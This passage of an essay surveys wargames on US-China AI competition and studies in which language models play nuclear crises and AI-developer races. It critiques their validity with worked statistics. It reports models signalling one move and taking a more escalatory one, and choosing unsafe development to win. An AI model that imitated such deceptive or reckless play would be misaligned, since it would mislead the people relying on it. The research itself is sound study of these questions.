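This could make an agreement to slow AI progress harder to negotiate. Americans who campaign for one might be repeating an argument that China also spreads for its own purposes, and their opponents could use that to discredit them. If officials treated every such campaign as foreign interference, they would overlook Americans who sincerely want caution. RAND wrote China's part in the scenario, so the scenario isn't evidence of whether China would behave this way.

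In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosted a game with a similar premise for members of Congress, about a conflict between China and Taiwan. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

### What players did when they didn't know the rival's AI

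CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop crisis games run in early 2023 as an experiment on distrust. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers invented three countries to keep opinions about real ones out of the results. The players advised Green State, which has a treaty to defend Orange State. Orange has a territorial dispute at sea with Purple State, and both Green and Purple have nuclear weapons.

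The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and their government's aims, but different intelligence about Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and decision-making, while the other knew only that Purple had such AI.

Purple made the same increasingly aggressive moves against everyone, whatever the players did. Wargamers call this a 1.5-sided design. The players think their opponent is responding to them, but the researchers keep its moves fixed so they can compare the groups.

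In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. In the second round, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers, among others. In the third round, Purple also attacked Green's early-warning radars, airfields and ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

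Most results showed no statistically significant difference between players who knew Purple's AI capabilities and players who did not. Both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, applied similar pressure overall, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. But in the third round, the players who did not know chose a stronger conventional counterattack, arguing that a hard blow might end the conflict sooner. The players who knew preferred limited strikes that left both sides a way out.

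Some first-round choices suggest the same thing. Each response had an escalation level from 1 to 6. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose level 1 ten times, while players who didn't know chose it four times. Level 3 made up 36% of the informed group's choices and 60% of the uninformed group's. CSIS interprets the stronger responses as attempts to learn what the rival could do and how determined it was.

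Ignorance led to more diplomatic contact as well as hostility, and the uninformed group wanted each side to understand the other's AI better. That group also sent more surveillance forces to the region, despite the risk that Purple would mistake them for preparations to attack. Inspections that both sides had agreed to could provide some of the same information with less risk of misunderstanding.

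The experiment is too small to settle much. The researchers reported six main comparisons between the groups, and one was significant. If knowledge of the rival's AI made no difference at all, and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

The comparisons are not really independent, so this is only a rough guide. The players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so their choices are weaker evidence than 29 separate decisions would be.

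A small experiment can also miss a real effect. With 14 people in each group, for example, a standard test would not find a significant difference if 7 people in one group and 11 in the other made the same choice. CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to calm a crisis as to destabilise one, a stronger claim than so few players can support. Its researchers acknowledge the small number of observations and would like to include more players from outside the United States.

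Even so, the experiment comes closer than the other exercises to directly testing how uncertainty affects rivals. It gives some support to Kreps's concern that governments assume the worst when they can't see what a rival has. But the players were uncertain about AI in a rival's armed forces during a military crisis. A government that doesn't know how close its rival is to AGI may have more time to find out, but also more to lose if it guesses wrong.

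In October 2025, Stanford University's Hoover Institution held a public panel in Washington on how AI might stabilise or escalate a crisis between the United States and China. A journalist's account, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes a game in Washington with a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists. The game illustrated how a defensive system that uses AI could make a military crisis escalate out of control.

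### When does a preventive attack become attractive?

A government that fears its rival's progress could also try to stop it by force. According to a RAND analysis quoted in the newsletter Import AI, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, expect rapid change, and think that whoever gets AGI first will keep the advantage.

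A small calculation shows why these beliefs matter. Suppose a government thinks that its rival will reach AGI first with probability *p*, and that an attack would cut this probability in half. If being second costs *L* and the attack costs *K*, including the harm from retaliation, attacking looks better than waiting when

½*pL* > *K*.

In an example with illustrative numbers, *K* is 20. If the government expects to catch up after a few years, *L* might be 50, and the government would attack only if it thought the rival had more than an 80% chance of being first. If it expects the rival to dominate permanently, *L* might be 100, and the threshold falls to 40%.

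The same formula shows what might prevent an attack. Fear of nuclear retaliation raises *K*, and a credible guarantee of autonomy lowers *L*. Inspections could lower *p* if they showed that the rival was further behind than the government had feared, but they would raise *p* if they showed that the rival was about to succeed.

Spreading data centres over many sites, or putting them underground, would make an attack less effective but would also make them harder to inspect. Plan A would make inspection easier but an attack more effective, which is why Friedman feared that it might tempt a government to strike first. In the example with permanent domination, if an attack could completely remove the rival's chance of being first, the threshold would fall from 40% to 20%.

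RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND built to study the conditions under which competitors would use cyberattacks, military force or other extreme measures to slow a rival's AI progress. Its designers also want to know how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players take, and what steadies or destabilises the competition. RAND describes its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they are better evidence about which questions matter than about how often such attacks would happen.

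In Root's mathematical models, the payoffs lead both sides to sabotage each other. Human players may see the payoffs differently, misread a warning, or refuse to attack. In Intelligence Rising, the side that was behind sometimes struck first. According to Import AI's reading of RAND's analysis, the leader is more likely to attack, because it has an advantage to preserve. Both could be true, since each side may believe that time favours the other.

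Another RAND game, Tsunami, covers a longer period. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents it as a way to explore how national leaders might deal with economic, military and cultural problems while developing AGI and introducing it into their societies.

### What changes when somebody plays the rival

If RAND added a second committee to Two Moonshots to play the Chinese leadership, that committee would learn in the second turn that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and had asked Washington for help. If the American committee then offered the company classified data and more electricity, the Chinese committee would see the American government speeding up a project that might already have succeeded. The Chinese committee might respond by expanding its own programme, which would confirm the fears of the Americans who had wanted to accelerate.

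Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to make itself safer makes its rival feel less safe. Some of the American participants probably imagined such a reaction, but they never had to deal with Chinese players who had fears and information of their own.

A second committee could also respond to the participants who wanted an entente. It might refuse, ask for limits on American companies, or accept and secretly continue its programme. Somebody would then have to decide how much advantage the Americans should give up and what the Chinese must show in return. In the original exercise, a participant could recommend an entente without facing these questions.

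The CSIS game has a related limitation. Purple is scripted to escalate whatever Green does, so diplomacy can't succeed, even when a real opponent would have welcomed it. Players who concluded that restraint doesn't work would have learned this from the script, when a rival who could respond might have kept an agreement.

In two-sided exercises, each team changes the situation for the other, so no two runs develop in the same way and researchers need many more runs to isolate the effect of a single rule. Players on both sides may also be American or European, as they mostly were in Intelligence Rising. CSIS recommends that the United States and China take part in unofficial exercises and discussions before a crisis, so that each learns how the other would handle one. Its researchers would like officials from both countries to meet before a crisis in the Taiwan Strait to discuss how automated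 weapons networks affect escalation.

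## What happens when language models play the rivals?

Running a two-sided game with human players often enough to test even one rule would be slow and expensive. If inspections cut the share of broken agreements from 60% to 40%, researchers would need about 95 games with inspections and 95 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. That total is more than four times the number of games in the Intelligence Rising study, which took almost four years.

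Some researchers have therefore given the roles to language models, which learn to write from huge amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change only one condition. They can also make a model write down its reasons before every move and compare them with what it does. But the results apply to human leaders only if the models play roughly as people do.

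### Do models choose what experts would choose?

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same game to people and to language models. The 214 human players came from the armed forces, government, intelligence agencies and universities, and worked in 48 teams. They advised the American president in a crisis between a US aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, the players set rules for using force, including the use of a new AI weapon. Before the second move, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews, and the players then planned what to do next.

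Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the game separately, 80 times in each set-up. A single model wrote the whole discussion for a team of six and then chose the team's actions. The researchers compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no significant difference for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts on fewer actions. The models may differ from the experts on more actions than these results show, because a test with 48 human teams can miss a moderate difference.

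In the simulated discussions, players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". This persisted even when the prompt told players that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. This would be a serious problem in a simulation of treaty talks. In RAND's exercises, people advising the same government disagreed about China because they feared different things, and these models could not have reproduced that disagreement.

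*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a later test, a five-turn exercise that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Afterwards, the attachés and outside experts on Russia judged how believable the model had been.

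The experts found the model's behaviour coherent and sometimes difficult to counter. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and staged media footage. The allies then disagreed about whether to continue. But the experts thought the model was more rational than the Kremlin would be. It never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate move, and it often didn't explain why it chose one action over another. The prompt included a penalty for escalation, which probably explains some of the caution.

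Participants also felt that the model sometimes kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. Such a rival would have limited use in testing an agreement, because players could not find out whether showing restraint would lead the rival to do the same.

### Public signals and private actions

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the fullest study so far, describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which language models play both sides. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning across 329 turns.

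One of the two fictional states has better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army. In each turn, both models assess the situation and the rival's credibility, forecast the rival's next move, and then choose a signal and an action. The signal is a public declaration of what the state will do, and the action need not match it. The models choose at the same time from 30 options, which range from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scores each option between −95 and 1,000, but the models don't see the scores.

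Each model receives a record of the rival's signals and actions over the past five turns. If the rival went far beyond its signal with a nuclear-level action, a second record preserves this betrayal for longer. The second record loses about 15% of its weight each turn, so about a fifth is left after ten turns. Payne added this rule because people remember a dramatic betrayal better than a routine event. Since the long memory of betrayal was built into the game, we can't treat it as something the models revealed.

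The next table shows how often the models did what they had announced.

| Model | Action matched the signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. In *Shall we play a game?*, a short account of the study, Payne (2026) interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

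The scoring may exaggerate the pattern. An action counts as matching the signal if it is within 50 points of it, and the conventional options have similar scores. A state that announced military exercises (40 points) and then launched a full-scale assault (80 points) would count as a match, but one that threatened a nuclear strike (350 points) and then carried out a limited one (450 points) would not, although it went only one step further. The turns are also sorted by how extreme the action was, which tends to pick out those in which the action exceeded the signal.

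It is also unclear how much a signal could deceive a rival. One passage in the paper describes signals as communication within the turn, but according to others, the rival sees a signal only afterwards, alongside the action. If the second description is right, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the rival about the current turn.

### Trust, deadlines and escalation

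In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, but its reputation for honesty did not protect it. The other models learned that they could escalate safely, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against them. A country that reliably kept an AI treaty could be in the same position if its rivals did not expect it to respond to cheating.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with deadlines. The average score of its actions rose from 78 to 200, and it won six of its eight games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight, compared with 17% of its open-ended games. This fits the theory that cooperation is hardest to sustain near the end of a game. But the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat meant the end of the player's regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't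 fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19, it announced a nuclear campaign and carried it out. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but its last signal was honest. Gemini either did not see the signal or did not believe it.

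An accident then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. In Payne's game, any nuclear-level action has a 5% to 15% chance of escalating one to three steps further than the model chose. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. Only the model that acted learns that the escalation was an accident, so its rival cannot tell it from a betrayal, much as inspectors might not be able to tell a mistake in a record from a deliberate falsehood.

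Payne concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it. The evidence is one game per model, played against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In this game, a credible rival is one that does what it says, including attacking. An agreement to slow AI progress depends on a narrower belief, that the rival will hold back.

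Threats didn't work well either. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. Repeated cooperation depends on such threats, so treaties would be harder to sustain if people reacted the same way.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving ground, including one to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire, and no model chose any of them in any game. However, the rules gave the models little reason to choose them. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. If both sides held back, neither gained anything, so the only shared benefit of an agreement was avoiding losses. Some scenarios also included a warning that a state would lose its allies if it backed down. In the George Mason game, where the prompt penalised escalation,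 the model stayed below open conflict. The models and scenarios were different, but the contrast suggests that much of what looks like a model's character may come from the rules.

In the book chapter *AI as Strategist*, RAND's Michael Mazarr (2026) reports informal trials in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reacted to each other's moves. Even models that recognised the risks of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. Mazarr is concerned with a future where governments let models guide their strategy faster than people can follow. In that future, the way models play would matter whether or not people play the same way.

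### A race between AI developers

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which language models negotiate an AI treaty, a pause or a safety commitment, though a limited search may have missed one. In the closest experiments, models make choices about safety. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), they play regulators, developers and users. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), the prompt lets a regulator trust developers or verify their systems before deployment, and lets a developer move quickly or cautiously.

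Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compare how language models and people play a game in which two AI companies race. In each round, each company secretly chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. But a winner that chose unsafe development in any round may lose everything. The probability of this is the share of its rounds that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

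The rules make it very tempting to cheat once. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, and the rival always chooses safe development. A company that does the same earns 1 in each round and half of the prize, or

9 × 1 + 50 = 59.

If it chooses unsafe development just once, it earns 2.4 in that round and wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, its chance of losing everything is only 0.90 × 1/9 = 10%, so cheating is worth

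0.90 × (8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100) ≈ 99.

The rival sees each choice after the round and can respond in the next, but nobody knows whether there will be a next round.

Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano close to the human average at 54%. No model's play was nearly as varied as people's. A computer analysis sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. Because a single cheater can ruin an agreement, a simulation without unusual players may badly misjudge how often agreements fail.

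Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but it worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model understood its choice.

The description of the game also affected how the models played. In one test, the researchers presented the race through different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six comparisons between a story and a plain version of the game showed different behaviour when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the game was identical. The way the researchers assigned the letters could explain some of this.

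The personality assigned in the prompt had a large effect, unlike in the earlier comparison with security experts. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 6% of the rounds it was leading when it played a cautious executive, and in 63% when it played one who liked risk. So some newer models can represent different attitudes, but the researcher who writes the prompt then determines much of the result.

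The game also leaves out the most important danger in a race to transformative AI, a disaster that harms everyone. In the game, a disaster harms only the winner, and the loser keeps what it has earned. Playing safely protects a model's own payoff, so the results don't show whether models would accept a loss to protect everyone.

### From models to human leaders

Payne found that the models often reasoned about credibility like Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between nuclear powers. Models learn from text that includes a great deal of writing about strategy, so they may simply be repeating Schelling. If so, their agreement with him is little evidence that real leaders think this way.

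Models also repeat their instructions. In one passage from the scenarios about a rising power, Claude attributes the words "this opportunity may not come again" to the scenario itself, yet Payne counts this argument as support for a theory about how such powers behave. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool, in several cases while playing a leader whom the briefing called unpredictable and dramatic.

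Payne answers that every model played both leaders, and that models with identical briefings behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the briefings did not determine everything, but it doesn't show that Claude and Gemini differ in the way two presidents do. The differences may not last either, because new models come out quickly. Payne's February 2026 paper used Claude Sonnet 4, and Pham and colleagues were testing Claude Sonnet 5 by that August.

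The models' written reasoning reveals less about how they decide than it seems to. In Payne's design, a model writes its assessment before it chooses, so the assessment can influence the choice. Lamparth and colleagues found that longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices, which suggests that the text does affect what a model chooses. Even so, the reason a model gives may not be what determined its choice.

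### Screening a treaty before people play it

Simulated games could be useful even if models are poor substitutes for leaders. Lamparth and colleagues warn against using models in real military decisions, but note that governments could use simulations to test many more scenarios and ways to avoid accidental escalation than human wargames allow. Payne makes a similar case for running thousands of games. Researchers could also test drafts of an AI treaty this way, for example by varying the inspections or the procedures after a failed check.

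Such runs would be most convincing when they exposed a loophole. For example, a model playing an AI company might move its research to a kind of data centre that the treaty does not cover. That gap would exist whether or not a human executive would have noticed it. In the George Mason game, the model invented a legal justification for Russia's presence that the allies found awkward to answer. A model could exploit weaknesses in a treaty's wording in the same way.

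A treaty that language models never violate in simulation could still fail in practice. If 1,000 independent games pass without a violation, we can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 0.3% per game, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But this limit applies only to the model and prompt tested, not to human governments, which may be more inventive or have more to gain from cheating.

Screening could also reject a good treaty. If models made as few concessions as they did in Payne's games, a treaty that people would have kept might fail in simulation. Researchers could reduce this risk by first checking that the models can follow the rules, then trusting only comparisons that hold across several models and wordings. People could then play the few remaining designs. If the last two differed as much as the treaties in the first example, it would still take about 190 games with human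 players to tell which was better.

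## How much can these games prove?

Players of Intelligence Rising usually broke the few agreements they made to slow AI. Whether we should expect the same of governments depends on the game's external validity, which is how well behaviour in the game predicts behaviour in the world. Nobody can measure this directly, because no governments have yet signed a treaty like the ones in the game. But we can look for features of the game that would lead players to break agreements even if real governments would keep them.

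### The designers as witnesses

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher designed the game, ran it, ruled on the players' moves, recalled what had happened and helped write the study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators in this position push the story in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. The three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruited new facilitators through professional networks.

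Some of the findings come close to restating the game's design. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments to clean up, unless the governments acted early. They report that in most games the companies' progress outpaced the governments' ability to plan. Players seldom avoided the difficulty built into the game, but that isn't independent evidence that real governments would fall behind. Facilitators also helped produce the crowded last turn, when several teams reach transformative AI together. The missing breakthrough sometimes came from a team's published research, and sometimes the facilitator introduced it as an independent discovery.

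Even honest facilitators can misremember how often players break agreements, because a betrayal in the last ten minutes makes a better story than a treaty that held. Suppose that players made ten agreements and broke five. If the facilitators remember all five broken agreements but only two of the others, they will recall that players broke five out of seven, or 71%, rather than 50%.

These weaknesses are common in wargaming. In his lecture slides, Reddie (2024), of the University of California, Berkeley, lists biased samples, adjudication, sponsors' influence and the difficulty of replicating games. He also says organisers often collect data only incidentally, don't share it and treat their designs as intellectual property. Clients paid for 22 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which gave the facilitators no obvious reason to prefer games in which treaties broke down. But the charity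 that has owned the game since 2024 exists partly to raise awareness of AI risk, and games that end in disaster probably serve that purpose better.

Researchers who did not attend the games could check some of the findings. The games ran mainly on Google Slides and Discord, so many of the teams' orders and private messages may still exist. If the players consented, researchers could count the agreements and see who broke them.

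### What the players expected

People in a study often guess what the organisers are looking for and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell players that they will encounter dynamics "representative of the future of AI tech development" and that they were invited for their background in developing or regulating AI. A player who has just read this may well expect a race and help to create one.

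The players' concern about AI risk could instead make the findings more convincing. People who worry about unsafe AI should be more cautious than the average president or chief executive. The facilitator also reminded nearly every team about to deploy that it could wait, which if anything encouraged caution. If these players still deployed, less worried leaders probably would too.

This argument would be stronger if the players had been acting as themselves. The slides ask them to act as their character might. A player who thinks technology executives are reckless will play one recklessly, even if she is cautious herself. Her decision to deploy is then closer to a forecast about executives by someone who already worries about them. The players may also have read the same writing on AI races as the designers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that later players knew more about AI risk,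 and that this knowledge focused the games on race dynamics and coordination problems.

Western players who portray China add their own assumptions, and the facilitators doubted whether a player's confidence in a role made the portrayal more accurate. Invented countries don't completely solve this problem. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) report in *Wargames as Data* that players of their nuclear game SIGNAL, which had an unlabelled map, treated the large nation at the top as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. In a game about AI, invented countries would also remove part of what we want to know, which is how the actual Chinese and American governments would treat each other.

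The players of Intelligence Rising were also mostly young, well educated and affluent. Reddie and colleagues note that scholars disagree about how much this matters. Some think researchers can learn about strategic decisions only from senior policymakers, while others think senior people and the public behave rather similarly.

### Rules that invite deception

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that most teams deceived others in most games, but the rules make this easy. Players can hide their research, they win by getting ahead, and after they sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each of them whether they want to break it.

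Even a small effect of that question on each team could change the result a good deal. Suppose that each of four signatories has a 10% chance of thinking of cheating and doing it. At least one of them then cheats with probability

1 − 0.90⁴ ≈ 34%.

If the question raises each team's chance to 20%, the figure becomes

1 − 0.80⁴ ≈ 59%.

About a quarter of all agreements would then fail only because the facilitator asked teams whether they were complying, even though four in five teams would honestly answer yes. Real governments can think of cheating without being prompted, so the question may make the game more realistic. But nobody knows how often players would have cheated without it.

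The goals that designers give players may matter even more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small trial at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in which language models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the models chose their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have proved that the goal was responsible. Still, a designer who tells people to win should consider how much of the resulting conflict comes from that instruction.

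*AGI development role-playing game*, a variant of Intelligence Rising by people who had played it, makes declaring a winner optional, and some groups already play without one. A facilitator could measure how much deception comes from the wish to win by telling half of the groups that there would be a winner and the other half that there would not, then comparing their games.

### Is the game really zero-sum?

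Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain the deception by calling the game implicitly zero-sum. The game isn't strictly zero-sum, because every team loses if global stability collapses or somebody deploys an unsafe system. Two rivals in a zero-sum game would have nothing to cooperate about, but these teams all have an interest in preventing those outcomes.

But the game becomes much closer to zero-sum if a player cares only about winning. Suppose that two teams are ready to deploy and that each system is safe with probability 0.80. A team values its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at *v*. If both deploy, both systems are safe with probability 0.64, and each team then has an even chance of being the winner. Deploying is worth

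0.32 + 0.32*v*,

and holding back while the rival deploys alone is worth

0.80*v*.

Holding back is better when 0.48*v* is greater than 0.32, so *v* must be above two thirds.

A player who cares only about winning sets *v* at zero and always deploys, because she counts a safe defeat as no better than a disaster. A player who considers the rival's safe victory three quarters as good as her own should hold back, even if the rival has promised nothing. Nobody held back in the 43 games. Players may have thought a rival's victory would be terrible, or they may only have wanted to win the game. The American player in the Singapore game later regretted treating another team's victory as little better than everyone's defeat.

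A real government might also set *v* close to zero if it thought a rival with transformative AI would rule it forever, and then the actual race would be nearly zero-sum too. The game can show what follows from that belief, but not whether governments hold it.

### A known ending and little to lose

Players know roughly when the game will end, so game theorists would expect them to break hurried agreements in the final turn, even if they might have kept a longer treaty.

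Players also lose very little by cheating. A government that breaks a treaty may face sanctions, war or electoral defeat, while a player risks at most annoying a friend. *Wargames as Data* argues that consequences in a game matter only as much as the players care about its outcome. Players who don't care may make careless moves that nobody would make in office. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a related hypothesis from the scholar Emery, that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames are more likely to end in escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the moral costs of conflict. In Intelligence Rising, a war may consist of a few dice rolls and a short description from the facilitator.

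There is a little evidence that boredom does not explain much of the cheating. Players who met in person were often more engaged and creative than those online, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought this difference did not directly affect how the stories developed. If boredom explained much of the cheating, the facilitators should have seen more of it online. Their view is only an impression, however, and they did not compare the two formats systematically.

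Games also reward action. League and Dawson observe that players have a strong bias toward action that real decision-makers do not share. In Intelligence Rising, each team chooses two policy actions every turn and assigns work to all of its researchers. A real government could spend the two years covered by a turn mostly waiting.

Those two years pass in about half an hour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments build trust over years, but no player had more than a few hours to build any. Officials who had inspected each other's data centres for a decade might be much slower to cheat than two players who had met the same day.

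The short time also makes agreements easier to reach. Two or three people can commit a superpower to a treaty without consulting its ministries or getting it through a legislature, and they can skip the years of technical work that inspections would require. The game may therefore exaggerate both how easily rivals sign an agreement and how readily they break it, so we can't simply correct its results in one direction.

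### Missing games and missing players

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had good reason to leave out the games with the policy tree, a list of measures for governing AI that was added later, since combining the two versions would have mixed the effects of different rules. But the excluded games might have gone better. In the older version, government players struggled to think of inventive or effective regulation. Players given a list of measures might have less trouble, and might set up inspections more often.

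If the facilitators published results for both versions, readers could compare them cautiously. Later players knew more about AI, and the facilitators did not choose at random which groups would use the policy tree. A difference in the results could come from the new rule, the new players or the news that year.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also discuss what the game leaves out. Its company teams are giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although small start-ups were producing many of the most innovative systems. The game treats start-ups as sudden events, and it does not do very well at modelling companies that release their systems openly. Leaving out developers could make an agreement look easier to keep than it is. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 81% with four developers but 60% with ten.

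In the early free-form games, the designers tried adding other teams. Teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few available actions and usually made little difference. This supports leaving out a team of campaigners, for example, but not a start-up with a powerful system.

The designers sped up technical progress partly so that the political world would still be familiar when transformative AI arrived, and later found the faster pace surprisingly accurate. That accuracy supports the technology tree, but it is little evidence of whether players negotiate like diplomats.

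### What a few agreements can show

Even with perfect records, the number of agreements would limit what we could learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not give counts, so suppose that players made five agreements to slow AI progress and broke four. The estimated defection rate would be 80%, but with only five agreements, that estimate would depend heavily on luck.

A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate *p* at which players would break four or more out of five agreements only 2.5% of the time:

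5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.28.

Its upper end is the rate at which they would break four or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.99.

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 28%, which would mean players keep most of their agreements, to 99%, which would mean they keep almost none. The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows if players always break four agreements in five.

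| Agreements | Broken | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |

The finding that no team delayed deployment over safety seems firmer, because it covers all 43 games. If teams delayed in 6.7% of games in the long run, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 independent games would be

(1 − 0.067)⁴³ ≈ 5%.

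So even this result is compatible with a rate of nearly 7%, or about one game in 15. Some games also ended before anyone could deploy. If a team had to decide whether to deploy in only 20 games, the rate could be about 14% by the same calculation.

The games weren't independent either. They shared three facilitators, and some of the players belonged to the same circles. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of games by

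1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of games in each cluster and *ρ* is how strongly results within a cluster resemble each other. If we treat each facilitator's games as a cluster of about 14 and set *ρ* at 0.1, the 43 games carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Zero delays would then allow a rate of about 15%.

More games of the same kind would reduce only the effect of luck. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of a biased language model to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A hundred weighings give a very precise answer that is still wrong, and so would a thousand games with the same rules and the same sort of players.

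### Possibilities instead of rates

A defender of these games could reply that their designers never set out to measure rates. Avin and colleagues designed the game mainly to train people who work on AI and to explore possible futures. Many wargamers describe their method in similar terms. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), wargames do not predict events or completely replicate reality, but they give insight into how people make decisions in war. The paper cites the wargamers Perla and McGrady, who advise combining games with analysis, exercises, history and experience.

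Forty-three games are quite good for finding possibilities. If something happens in 5% of games, the chance of seeing it at least once in 43 independent games is

1 − 0.95⁴³ ≈ 89%.

If something happens in 1% of games, there is about a 35% chance that the facilitators have seen it at least once. They have therefore probably seen most of the common ways players wreck an agreement, but they can't tell us how common each one is.

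To learn from one of these failures, we have to ask whether it depends on the game. In the Singapore game, China benefited because the American player, in a hurry, signed an amended text without noticing a missing line. A real government would have lawyers compare the drafts. The agreement was also in trouble because some companies had never signed it. This could easily happen in reality, since it doesn't depend on haste or inattention. A single game is enough to alert people who draft treaties to such a problem.

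Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022) that political scientists can use wargames to study rare events that are hard to observe, and to develop theories as well as test them. They emphasise ecological validity, meaning how closely a study's setting resembles the one in which people make the real decisions. A group arguing over a treaty under time pressure, with incomplete information, in some ways resembles a cabinet more than a person filling in a questionnaire alone does.

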